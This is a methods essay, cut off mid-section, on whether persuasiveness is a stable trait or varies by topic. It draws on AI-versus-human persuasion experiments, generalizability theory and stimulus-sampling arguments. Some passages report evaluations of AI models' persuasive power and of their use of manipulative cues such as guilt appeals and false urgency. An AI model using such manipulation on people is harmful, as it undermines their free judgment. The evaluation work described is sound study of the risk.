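# Whether persuasiveness is a stable trait of a persuader or varies by subject matter

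## What a persuasion score measures, and what it would mean for it to be stable

To persuade is to deliberately and successfully influence another person's mental state through communication, in circumstances that leave that person some freedom. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, borrows this definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. Political scientists and psychologists have long studied persuasion by experiment. More recently, AI developers and government institutes have measured how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can persuade people. These experiments usually score a persuader by the number of points it shifts opinion.

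Suppose a persuader talks to a few hundred people about whether the state should own the railways, and moves their average opinion by ten points on a 100-point scale. If persuasiveness is a trait of the persuader, as height is, the same persuader might also move opinion by ten points on childhood vaccination, pensions, or whether to buy a food supplement. If most of the effect came from something about railways, the shift on those other subjects might be only two points. This matters in practice because nobody can test a persuader on every subject. Researchers test a few, and then people describe the person or AI model as "persuasive" without saying which subjects were tested.

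The persuader is the person or AI model trying to change someone's mind, and the persuadee is the person whose mind the persuader is trying to change. A topic is the issue they argue about, such as the minimum wage. A stance is the side the persuader has to argue. Every topic has at least two stances, and a persuader may do well arguing for rail nationalisation but badly arguing against it. A domain is a broad area containing many topics, such as public policy, finance or health.

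Researchers have studied topic less than the other components of persuasion. Druckman points out that the field's classical framework covers a message's content and medium but not its topic. He names four broad areas of political persuasion (people and groups, policy issues, institutions, and products) and adds that each contains a lot of variation.

### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a design that is now common in research on AI persuasion. It runs like this:

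1. The persuadee reads a statement of a policy stance, one of ten about the UK, and rates it on three items from 0 to 100. The mean of the three is the starting attitude.
2. Software assigns the persuadee at random to an AI persuader, to a human persuader, or to a control chat in which ChatGPT-4o discusses something neutral and non-political.
3. The two parties exchange text messages for between two and ten turns. The median conversation with a persuader took six turns and 14 minutes. Persuadees did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine.
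4. The persuadee rates the same three items again.
5. The researchers compare the second ratings of people who met a persuader with the second ratings of people who had the control chat.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had some participants read a 200-word text by an AI model instead of talking to it. They rated their opinions before and after, as the participants who talked to the model did. The study defines the persuasive effect as the difference in mean opinion between the treatment and control groups after treatment. According to the supplement to the journal version, the control conversations were about topics such as cats, dogs, phones and books.

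In an invented example, 400 people rate the statement "the state should own the railways" and are split at random into a treatment group and a control group. Both groups start at an average of 48. After the conversations, the treatment group averages 60 and the control group 50. The treatment group rose by 12 points, but the persuasive effect is 60 − 50 = 10. The other two points would have appeared anyway, perhaps because people answer a little differently the second time they see a question.

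Random assignment doesn't make the two groups exactly equal, so researchers also adjust for the first rating. Suppose the treatment group started 2.5 points ahead of the control group and finished 12 points ahead. If people who start one point higher tend to finish 0.8 points higher, the head start accounts for 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 points of the final difference, so the effect is again 10 points.

Ten points is an average over persuadees. Everybody may have moved by ten, or one person in five may have moved by fifty while the rest stayed put. It is usually also an average over topics, which is easier to overlook. The statistical model in the 2026 experiments has roughly this form:

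$$\text{second rating} = b \times \text{first rating} + \text{issue} + \text{group} + \text{other terms} + \text{error}$$

The "group" term is the persuasive effect of a group such as AI models or elite competitive debaters. The "issue" term raises or lowers the expected second rating on a given issue by the same amount for everyone, including the control group, to account for some policies being more popular than others. Because the group term takes one value for all ten issues, the model cannot represent a persuader who does better on some issues than on others. Testing whether the effect differs by issue requires a further model, which Hackenburg and colleagues also fitted.

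A persuasion score also depends on what the control group sees. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave their control group flip cards with information that favoured one side. The measured effect is therefore how much more the AI model persuaded people than the cards did. The same model would probably score higher against a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats, and a score of zero against the cards would not mean that it had persuaded no one.

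Studies also report effects in different units. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, classified each answer as "supports" or "does not support", so a ten-point effect means ten more people in every hundred supporting the persuader's position. One of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus people donated, so a one-point effect means one extra penny per person.

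Persuadees give the second rating right after the conversation, so the score measures only the immediate shift. When the same researchers followed up with their persuadees five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Whether an effect lasts is a separate question from whether it carries over to another topic.

### Succeeding and trying

All of these scores measure efficacy, which is how far a persuader changes minds. Propensity is how often a persuader tries to, or how often it uses a given tactic. Akbulut and colleagues measure both. For efficacy, they compare changes in belief and behaviour with those in the flip-card group, and for propensity, they count the share of an AI model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as an appeal to guilt or a false sense of urgency. They found that how often the cues appeared did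 not consistently predict success. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm, Godbout and colleagues, 2025) measures only whether a model will try to argue for something harmful. Its persuadees are simulated, so there is no human mind to change.

An efficacy score can also reflect propensity, the model's willingness to persuade. If a model refuses to argue against vaccination, its conversations on that topic will change hardly anybody's mind, and its average score will drop even though nobody has heard its arguments. A low score on one topic may therefore reflect refusal rather than a lack of persuasive ability. Chen and colleagues guard against this confusion by reporting how often each chatbot agreed to try to persuade.

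### Three claims about stability

"This model is persuasive in general" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Level stability means that a persuader has about the same persuasive effect on every topic. If it holds, a persuader who moves people ten points on railways should move them about ten points on pensions. The claim only makes sense when effects on different topics are measured on the same scale. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants rated a policy in one domain, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds in another, and chose between two invented supplements in the third. A ten-point move towards a riskier fund and a ten-point move towards a policy are different quantities, and it isn't clear what it would mean to call them equal.

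Rank stability means that persuaders keep the same order from topic to topic, even if all the effects rise or fall. If it holds, whoever did better on railways will also do better on pensions, but we can't predict from this how large the effect on pensions will be. Chen and colleagues report that the size of the effects varied between their two issues but the order of the AI models was much the same. They infer from this that a model's persuasive ability "generalizes across issues".

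Personality psychologists make a similar distinction, but about change over time rather than across topics. Noba's teaching text *Personality Stability and Change* separates absolute stability (a person keeps the same score) from differential stability (people keep the same order). In its example, most people run five kilometres more slowly at 55 than at 35, but those who were fast for their age at 35 may still be fast for their age at 55.

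The remaining claim is that the gap between two kinds of persuader, in practice AI and human, is stable. This means that the average AI model beats the average human by a similar margin on every topic. The weaker version is only that AI stays ahead. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two on ten issues and found AI ahead on all of them, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, though some of that spread must be sampling error. Under either version, the ranking within each kind could still change with the topic. For example, two AI models could swap places from one topic to the next while both stay ahead of every human.

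An invented table shows how much the claims can differ. Its entries are persuasive effects in percentage points, assumed for now to be exact.

| Case | Persuader | Rail ownership | Childhood vaccination | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order holds | Anna | 14 | 5 | 9.5 |
| | Ben | 11 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Order reverses | Anna | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| | Ben | 6 | 10 | 8 |

In the case where the order holds, level stability fails badly. Anna loses nine points, nearly two thirds of her effect, when she moves from railways to vaccination. Ben also loses nine points, so Anna stays three points ahead. Vaccination is harder for both of them, which researchers call a topic effect. If one team tested Anna only on vaccination and another tested Ben only on railways, they would publish scores of 5 and 11. A reader comparing the two papers would conclude that Ben is more than twice as persuasive, even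 though Anna is more persuasive on both topics.

Here too, the ranking can stay the same while the gap changes. If Ben scored 4.5 on vaccination instead of 2, Anna would still be ahead on both topics, but her lead would shrink from three points to half a point.

In the case where the order reverses, Anna is four points better than Ben on railways and four points worse on vaccination, though both persuaders and both topics average 8. All of the variation in these four scores comes from the persuader-by-topic interaction, which is how much better or worse someone does on a topic than their general ability and the topic's general difficulty would predict. Someone who tested Anna and Ben only on railways would choose Anna for a vaccination campaign, even though Ben is more persuasive on that topic.

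The idea that one kind of persuader wins on every subject is very old. In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias tells Socrates that he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to visit patients who refused medicine or surgery, and has persuaded them after the doctor had failed. This evidence lacks a control group, since the patients had already heard the doctor. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before the Assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get it if he wanted it, and that the same is true of every other profession. Gorgias is claiming that orators are more persuasive than experts on every subject. He doesn't say that an orator moves people equally far on all subjects, and he doesn't rank one orator against another. Socrates then gets him to agree that the advantage depends on the audience, since the orator is more convincing than the doctor "to the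 crowd", meaning people who don't know medicine, but not to people who do.

Real scores, unlike Anna's and Ben's, are inexact. Suppose that second ratings, adjusted for first ratings, have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that each persuader talks to 200 people on each topic. The difference between Anna and Ben on one topic then has a standard error of 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2 points. (The control group doesn't affect this error, because the same control average is subtracted from both scores.) A true lead of three points is only one and a half standard errors, so an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about two times in three. The change in the lead from one topic to the other has a larger standard error, about 2.8 points. The experiment would usually detect the full reversal in the table, which is a change of eight points, but would almost always miss a reversal that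 took Anna from one point ahead to one point behind.

An AI model can easily hold two hundred conversations per topic, far more than most people could manage. In the first two of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 6,489 conversations with unconstrained AI models, or about 650 for each of the ten issues. The 56 elite debaters in the first experiment held 1,030 conversations in total, an average of about 18 each and fewer than two each per issue. With the same spread of ratings, a single debater's average on a single issue would have a standard error of roughly 15 points. Data like these can show whether debaters as a group do better on some issues than on others, but not whether a particular debater is better on pensions than on immigration.

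## Splitting a score into persuader, topic and their pairing

Each conversation yields one number: the persuadee's second rating, adjusted for the first, minus the control group's average on the same topic. That number is a sum of five parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{overall mean} + \text{persuader effect} + \text{topic effect} + \text{persuader-by-topic interaction} + \text{noise}$$

The overall mean is the average persuasive effect across all persuaders and topics. The persuader effect is how far one persuader's average lies above or below that mean, and the topic effect is the same difference for a topic. The sum of these three is the predicted effect for a given persuader on a given topic. The interaction is how far that persuader's average effect on that topic differs from the prediction. Noise is variation specific to a single conversation, such as variation due to who the persuadee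 was.

In the earlier example of the invented persuaders Anna and Ben, when their order holds across topics, the overall mean is 8, Anna's persuader effect is +1.5 and the topic effect of railways is +4.5. The prediction for Anna on railways is 8 + 1.5 + 4.5 = 14, which equals her observed effect, so the interaction is zero. When the order reverses, all persuader and topic effects are zero, and the interactions are +2 and −2.

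With many persuaders and many topics, each part except the mean has a variance, which is the average squared size of that part:

- V(persuader) is large if some persuaders do better than others on average over all topics.
- V(topic) is large if some topics are easier for everybody.
- V(interaction) is large if persuaders have strong and weak topics of their own. A Council of Europe text on test scores gives the classroom version: John is especially good on items 1 and 2, while Mary does badly on item 3 but very well on item 17.
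- V(noise) is large if the same persuader, arguing the same topic, gets very different results from one persuadee to the next.

Whether persuasiveness is a stable trait depends mostly on how V(persuader) compares with V(interaction). The ratio V(persuader) / [V(persuader) + V(interaction)] is the expected correlation between persuaders' true effects on two randomly chosen topics. If it is near 1, rank stability holds. V(topic) doesn't affect this ratio, because an easy topic raises every persuader's score equally. Level stability is stricter because it requires both V(topic) and V(interaction) to be close to zero.

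The interaction can be large even when persuaders rank in the same order on every topic, because a lead that shrinks from one topic to the next also counts as interaction. So it helps to look at the individual scores as well as the variance.

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives real figures for such a split, from a study of physical attractiveness in which 31 people judged photographs of 60 faces. Differences between judges accounted for 15% of the variance, differences between faces for 26%, and the pairing of judge and face for 33%. The remaining 26% was error.

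### Generalizability theory

The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the first article on generalizability theory in 1963. Classical test theory divides a score into a "true" score and a single error term. Cronbach's group wanted to measure each source of error separately, such as the version of the test a pupil sat, the day and the examiner.

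*Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) describes generalizability theory as concerned with how well one can infer a "universe score" from a set of observations. The universe is the set of all conditions that the investigator would have accepted as equally good. For a persuader, the universe score is the average persuasive effect over every topic that the researcher would have been willing to use. The teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) points out that two investigators may define the universe differently without either being wrong, but that a result for one universe may be of little interest to someone who cares about the other.

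The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in persuaders' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them. If every persuader argues the same topics, it is

$$\frac{V(\text{persuader})}{V(\text{persuader}) + \dfrac{V(\text{interaction})}{\text{topics}} + \dfrac{V(\text{noise})}{\text{topics} \times \text{conversations per topic}}}$$

More topics shrink both error terms. More conversations per topic shrink only the last one.

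Suppose the persuader effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the interactions 3 points, and single conversations 20 points, so the variances are 4, 9 and 400. Each persuader holds 100 conversations on each topic. On a single topic, the coefficient is 4 / (4 + 9 + 4), or about 0.24. On ten topics, it is 4 / (4 + 0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.75.

| Topics | Conversations per topic | Conversations per persuader | Coefficient |
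| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.90 |

Holding ten times as many conversations on the one topic, 1,000 in all, raises the coefficient only from 0.24 to 0.30. Even infinitely many would raise it only to 4/13, or about 0.31, because a persuader's particular advantage or disadvantage on that topic never averages out. Spreading the 1,000 conversations over ten topics raises the coefficient to 0.75.

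Brennan's example is a writing test, in which essay prompts correspond to topics. Pupils differ much more in which prompts suit them (a variance of 0.15) than in which raters suit them (0.04). With three prompts and two raters, the coefficient is 0.74. Doubling either the prompts or the raters gives twelve readings per pupil, but doubling the prompts raises the coefficient to 0.82, while doubling the raters raises it only to 0.78 by the same formula.

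All this assumes that the topics are a sample from a larger set. If a researcher cares only about the topics tested, then doing well on those topics is part of what the researcher wants to measure, and the interaction moves from the error to the numerator. Brennan's coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 when he makes this change. The difference is much larger in the invented example, where 1,000 conversations on railways give a coefficient of 13 / 13.4 = 0.97 for persuasiveness about railways and 0.30 for persuasiveness in general. A team could rerun its railway test, get nearly the same ranking, and reasonably call the test reliable, but still know very little about who is persuasive on other subjects.

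Hackenburg and colleagues treated persuaders and persuadees as samples from larger populations, but treated their ten issues as fixed. Their margins of error therefore cover new persuaders and persuadees, but not new issues.

The coefficient also depends on who is being compared. If the persuader effects had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 2, perhaps because all the persuaders were similar AI models, ten topics would give a coefficient of 0.43 instead of 0.75. If the standard deviation were 4 points, as it might be in a group of novices and champions, the coefficient would be 0.92. Persuaders are equally consistent across topics in all three cases, but they are easier to rank when their effects are further apart.

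For claims about the size of an effect, topic difficulty becomes a source of error as well. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in their review *Generalizability Theory*, call these absolute decisions, as opposed to relative decisions about order. Suppose topic effects have a standard deviation of 4 points. A persuader's average over ten topics then has a standard error of √((16 + 9 + 4)/10) = 1.7 points as an estimate of its average over all topics, ignoring error in the control group. With one topic the standard error is 5.4 points, so a measured effect of ten points is compatible with a general average of five, or of fifteen. (Predicting the effect on one particular new topic is harder still.)

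### What a design has to contain

To estimate all the parts separately, a study needs several persuaders who each argue the same several topics, with repeated conversations for every combination of persuader and topic. Statisticians call this a crossed design, and each combination a cell. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Average the conversations in each cell.
2. From each cell average, subtract the persuader's average and the topic's average, then add back the overall average. The remainder is the interaction plus whatever noise survived the averaging.
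3. Estimate that surviving noise from how much conversations differ within a cell. In the example it is 400/100 = 4.
4. Subtract it from the variance of the remainders. In the example this gives 13 − 4 = 9, which is V(interaction).
5. Take the variance of the persuaders' averages and subtract the error in them. With ten topics this gives 5.3 − 1.3 = 4, which is V(persuader).

Step 3 is impossible with only one conversation per cell. A researcher can still estimate how dependable the ranking is, because that estimate counts interaction and noise together as error. But the researcher can't tell whether Anna's bad result on pensions reflects a weakness on that topic or a stubborn persuadee.

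A study with one persuader and many topics can show that this persuader does better on some topics than on others, but not whether those topics are easy for everyone. In the example, the persuader's effects would have a standard deviation of 5 points across topics, and the researcher couldn't divide this variation between V(topic) and V(interaction). Akbulut and colleagues tested one AI model in policy, finance and health. This design can establish that the model's effect varies across domains, but not whether another model would have the same strong and weak domains.

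A study that tests many persuaders on one topic can't separate general ability from a knack for that topic. The persuaders' true effects would have a standard deviation of √(4 + 9) = 3.6 points, nearly double the true 2-point spread in general ability. Single-topic studies therefore exaggerate how much persuaders differ in general.

The problem is worse still if each persuader has its own topics, because easy topics raise the scores of whoever gets them, as railways raised Ben's when separate teams tested him and Anna. If topics are assigned at random, this adds error to the scores, but if persuaders choose their own, the advantage of a good choice looks like ability. Hackenburg and colleagues let the elite debaters vote on the issues, but avoided this problem by giving the other human persuaders the same issues.

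Judd and colleagues show that, for detecting an average difference between two conditions, a design in which each participant gets different stimuli has more statistical power than a crossed design with the same number of responses per participant, because it covers many more stimuli. Someone who only wants to know whether AI models out-persuade humans on average might therefore sensibly give each persuader different topics, though they would learn nothing about any individual persuader's consistency.

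Real studies are often partly crossed. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, several AI models argued about both immigration and the minimum wage, but the human persuasion condition covered only immigration. For the minimum wage, the researchers used a human advertisement from an earlier study. The persuaders also argued for immigration but against the higher minimum wage, so a difference between the two results could come from the topic or the stance.

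Two topics are also very few for estimating an interaction. Shavelson and Webb call the instability of estimated variances the "Achilles heel" of the theory, and note that V(persuader), the number people usually care about most, tends to be among the less stable. Estimates can even be negative, when the remainders in step 2 happen to vary less than noise alone would predict. Cronbach and his colleagues suggested replacing negative estimates with zero. This is reasonable, but a reported interaction of zero may then come from a study too small to find one.

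In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six AI models on four safety benchmarks, which here take the place of topics, and ran more than 60,000 scored evaluations. The generalizability coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the ranking could be almost anything from useless to very good. The interval was this wide despite the number of evaluations because the study had only six models and four benchmarks.

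Researchers who report an interaction between persuader and topic can use simulated data to check how much of it could come from noise and the estimation method. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses this check when measuring how far an AI model's ordering of outcomes changes with the instrument used to elicit it. The simulated data were the same size as the real data, but each model had a single set of preferences and the instrument made no difference, so any instrument effect in the results had to come from noise and the method. Persuasion researchers could simulate persuaders who have no strong or weak topics, then compare the apparent interaction with the one in their real data.

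### Why noisy scores make persuaders look inconsistent

One way to test rank stability is to score a group of persuaders on two topics and correlate the scores. Noise in the scores pulls this correlation towards zero even if the persuaders are perfectly consistent.

Suppose there is no interaction, and the persuader effects have a standard deviation of 2 points as before. Whoever is best on railways is also best on pensions, so the true correlation is 1. With 100 conversations per persuader per topic, each score has a true variance of 4 and a noise variance of 400/100 = 4, so the expected correlation is 4/8 = 0.5. With ten conversations per topic, the noise variance is 40 and the expected correlation is 4/44, or about 0.09. A researcher who saw 0.09 might wrongly conclude that persuasiveness is almost entirely specific to the topic.

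The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

$$\text{corrected correlation} = \frac{\text{observed correlation}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability on topic 1} \times \text{reliability on topic 2}}}$$

Reliability here is the share of the variance in persuaders' scores on one topic that isn't due to noise. To estimate it, a researcher can randomly split the persuadees on a topic into two halves, score every persuader in each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full set is 2r / (1 + r). In the last example, the reliability on each topic is 0.09, so the corrected correlation is 0.09 / 0.09 = 1, the true value. In the earlier example, with an interaction and 100 conversations per topic, the observed correlation would be about 0.24 and the reliability 13/17 = 0.76, so the corrected correlation is 0.31, which is also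 the true value.

Johnson (1950) warned against using Spearman's formula with reliability coefficients that count whatever is specific to one version of a test as error. For persuaders, the equivalent mistake would be to measure reliability by correlating scores on different topics. The observed correlation and the "reliability" would then both be 0.24, and the formula would return a perfect correlation of 1. It would do this for any data, because the researcher has counted as error the inconsistency across topics that the study was supposed to measure.

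*Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data* (Spearman, 1910) discusses another objection, that differences between successive measurements may not be accidental, because practice or fatigue may have changed the person in between. This is a fair objection for human persuaders, who may be better at their thirtieth conversation than at their first. If they argue railways in the morning and pensions in the afternoon, practice will look like a topic effect, or like an interaction if some persuaders learn faster than others. Randomizing the order of topics largely deals with this. The correction also assumes that errors on one topic are unrelated to errors on the other, which could fail if Anna talks to the same unusually easily persuaded people about both.

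Correcting a correlation for unreliability doesn't help when the data are very noisy. With 50 persuaders, an observed correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14. Dividing by a reliability of 0.09 raises the standard error to about 1.6, even though a correlation can't be larger than 1. The corrected correlation would be right on average, but too imprecise to be useful in any one study.

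### The older warning about single messages

Researchers on language and communication met the same problem decades before anyone tested a chatbot. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark warned that words and sentences differ from one another, just as people do. If an experimenter tests many people on a few words and accounts statistically only for differences between people, the results can't be generalized beyond those words. In simulations reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that tests that ignore one of these two kinds of variation can, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

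This could happen with persuasion. Suppose that AI models and humans are equally persuasive on average across topics, but that the gap between them varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 3 points. A team compares them on one topic, with 2,000 conversations on each side. The standard error of the gap is about 0.6 points, so the team has about a 70% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That finding will usually be correct about the topic tested, but a claim that AI models (or humans) are more persuasive in general would be false, and the large sample makes the team more likely to publish it.

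Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs brought the argument to communication research in 1983. They proposed that researchers use many messages in each experiment and treat them statistically as a sample, as they already did with participants. If a researcher compares one frightening leaflet with one calm one, any difference in their effects may come from something else about those two leaflets. Donald Morley preferred to let each study use a single message and then combine the studies by meta-analysis. Jackson, Jacobs and Daniel O'Keefe replied in *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* (1988) that designs with many messages are more dependable, more efficient and more practical.

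Pooling single-topic studies is a poor way to learn about individual persuaders. If each study tests different people on a different topic, even a perfect meta-analysis of the studies' average effects can't show whether anyone keeps their rank from one topic to another.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny complained in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that psychologists still seldom allowed for the sampling of stimuli. They recommended mixed models, which estimate the variation between people and between stimuli together. In *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, Clifford and Rainey (2023) offer a mixed model that estimates how much a treatment's effect varies across topics. After their 2012 paper, Judd and colleagues also pointed out that when a study has few stimuli, adding participants raises its statistical power only up to a ceiling, which may be far below 100%.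 In one research area they cite, the average study had 80 participants and only 12 stimuli.

Using a single topic also makes it unclear what the score measures. If Anna does well on railways, she may be persuasive, or she may just know a lot about railway finance. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, emphasise that failing to sample stimuli threatens construct validity (whether a study measures what it is supposed to measure) as well as generalisation.

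Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects that papers recommending dozens or hundreds of stimuli pay little attention to how researchers should choose them, and implicitly treat any set as a random sample. It recommends choosing stimuli to make sure that an effect occurs for the hypothesised reason. That is good advice for an experiment about why a message works, where a few carefully matched topics may be more useful than a hundred carelessly chosen ones. Ranking persuaders in general still requires many topics, because V(interaction) only averages out over topics. But the complaint about random samples also applies to the generalizability coefficient. If a researcher picks thirty topics because opinion on them is easy to move, a coefficient of 0.9 describes only how well the test ranks persuaders on topics of that sort.

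## Human persuaders across subjects

Few studies of human persuaders come close to the crossed design that would show whether people keep their rank from one subject to the next. Most researchers have used data that are easier to collect, such as votes in online debates, personality scores, or self-reports of how often others ask for their advice. Only some of these measure persuasion, while the others measure reputation or how persuasive people believe they are.

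### Five groups and ten issues

In the largest direct test, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with people on ten UK policy stances. The human persuaders were in five groups, which differed in pay and preparation as well as skill.

| Group | Persuaders | Conversations | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 | 1,108 | £12 | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
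| Selected laypeople | 87 | 993 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 1,081 | £30 | 16 hours' paid research and 7 hours' practice in total, plus coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |

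The coached debaters are the 43 of the 56 elite debaters who came back for a second experiment. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which rose with their persuasive effect relative to AI's.

Hackenburg and colleagues found the selected laypeople through a tournament. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) tried to persuade 2,634 people in 9,475 conversations. In each round, the researchers estimated every contestant's persuasive ability and advanced the best. They invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

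These 87 people moved opinion by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for the random laypeople. This difference would fit the tournament having picked out people with a lasting ability, but the selected group also had twice the hourly pay, much larger prizes, four days to think about the issues, and about 13 practice conversations each.

A rough calculation suggests how much of the gap the selection itself could have produced. The top tenth of a bell-shaped group scores about 1.75 standard deviations above the group's average. Part of that lead is luck, so the true advantage of the winners is smaller:

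$$\text{true advantage} = 1.75 \times \frac{V(\text{persuader})}{\sqrt{V(\text{persuader}) + V(\text{noise})/\text{conversations}}}$$

The following estimates assume that a single conversation has a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier examples, and that every contestant held 13 conversations. Most contestants went out early and held fewer, so the second assumption makes the tournament look like a better measure of ability than it was. If people's true abilities have a standard deviation of 3 points, the winners should be 2.5 points better than average, which is the whole gap. If the standard deviation is 2 points, they should be 1.2 points better, and if it is 0.7 points, only 0.15.

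### How much individuals differ

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated this standard deviation within each group. The estimate for the elite debaters was zero, meaning their results varied no more than chance would produce. The researchers replaced it with a figure pooled across the groups, about 0.7 points. The selected laypeople seem to have varied more. The researchers estimated a 0.09% chance that a new member of that group would beat the average AI effect of 13.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points.

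If 0.7 is right, the tournament mostly selected lucky people, and the selected laypeople did better because of money, notice and practice. It would also make rank stability among people of similar background a rather academic question. About two thirds of the members of a group would lie within 0.7 points of its average, so it would hardly matter which of them a campaign hired. The best individual estimate in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which is only 0.2 points above that group's average. (The statistical method pulls each person's score towards the group average, and pulls harder when there are few conversations to go on.)

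The 0.7 figure is imprecise, though. It comes from 318 individual scores, each based on about 13 conversations. With noise of 20 points per conversation, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 2.5, so a true standard deviation of 2 points is well within the margin of error. Even if it were 2 points, selection would explain at most about half the gap between selected and random laypeople.

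The published model can't show whether anyone is better on some issues than on others, because it has a term for the persuader but none for a particular persuader on a particular issue. The spread it attributes to general ability could even come from debaters who are each strong on some issues and weak on others. If a debater's conversations are spread evenly over ten issues, any two of them fall on the same issue about one time in ten, so the model counts about a tenth of the persuader-by-issue variance, V(interaction), as variance between persuaders. If debaters had no general differences but had strong and weak issues with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the model would report a persuader standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

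Hackenburg and colleagues have published their data, so another team could add the missing interaction term, but it might not learn much. The four groups in the first two experiments held 4,212 conversations, an average of 1.3 for each possible pairing of a persuader with an issue. By the same rough estimate as before, an analysis of these data would probably miss an interaction with a standard deviation below about 4 points, the size of the gap between random laypeople and elite debaters.

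The 9,475 tournament conversations would help show whether the same people persuade well across subjects, especially if contestants had to argue different issues in different rounds, because the survivors would then have done well on several. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the tournament as the same task on the same platform, but they don't say in the main text how they distributed the issues across rounds.

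The canvassers' results are the closest thing to a test of whether skill carries over to a new subject. They worked for a UK fundraising firm, and half of them had held more than about 10,000 conversations for various causes. On policy issues they moved opinion by 6.9 points, about the same as crowd workers with three hours' practice. So their fundraising experience gave them no visible edge on policy, at least in typed conversations with strangers, which may not suit people who normally talk face to face. Canvassers from the firm also took part in a separate experiment on donations, and judging by the head counts in the article, 17 people did both. Their results could be compared directly across two very different tasks, but in the main text Hackenburg and colleagues compare only group averages.

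Two other results bear on whether a human persuader's score is stable. People's effectiveness didn't decline over their sequence of conversations, so fatigue probably didn't distort the comparison between issues. After two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and review their own transcripts, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and contained more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

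### Ordinary people on three issues

Martin Naunov, Timothy Ryan and Carlos Rueda-Cañón ran a study that measured persuasion rather than reputation, and its design is in some ways better suited to the question. According to Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?*, more than 400 people, whom the researchers called senders, wrote arguments to persuade someone who disagreed with them about immigration, climate and transgender rights. More than 3,000 others rated their opinions on these issues from 0 to 10, read a randomly chosen argument against their own position, and rated the issue again. A control group of 500 gave both ratings without reading an argument.

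About 30% of the attempts moved the reader towards the sender's side and about 11% moved the reader away. The researchers couldn't distinguish the 11% from measurement error. If it was error, a similar share of readers presumably only appeared to move towards the sender, so the share of attempts that really worked may be closer to 20%.

If every sender wrote about all three issues, a researcher could correlate the senders' results on immigration with their results on climate. There were more than 9,000 readings, or about seven or eight per argument. That is too few to score any one sender, but with 400 senders the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.05, and a researcher could correct it for noise with Spearman's formula. However, if a sender wrote only one text about climate, a lucky choice of example could be mistaken for a talent for arguing about climate. Each sender would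 have to write several arguments on each issue to separate luck from talent.

The university's account gives no such correlation, but it reports that successful senders could see the issue from the other person's point of view, told personal stories and pointed to common ground. Those who stressed their political knowledge did worst, and piling up facts to prove the reader wrong didn't work either.

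Evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues points the other way. In 71% of the human conversations in their experiments, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. The studies differ in country, format and subject, so it's hard to say which difference matters. The qualities that make someone persuasive about transgender rights may be less useful for arguing about a tax. If so, an overall ranking of persuaders would depend on the mix of issues it covered.

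### Personality and confidence

If persuasiveness does belong to the person, it may come from personality, which people carry with them from subject to subject. Oreg and Sverdlik (2014), in *Source Personality and Persuasiveness*, tested this with the Big Five, a standard description of personality by five broad traits. They ran three studies:

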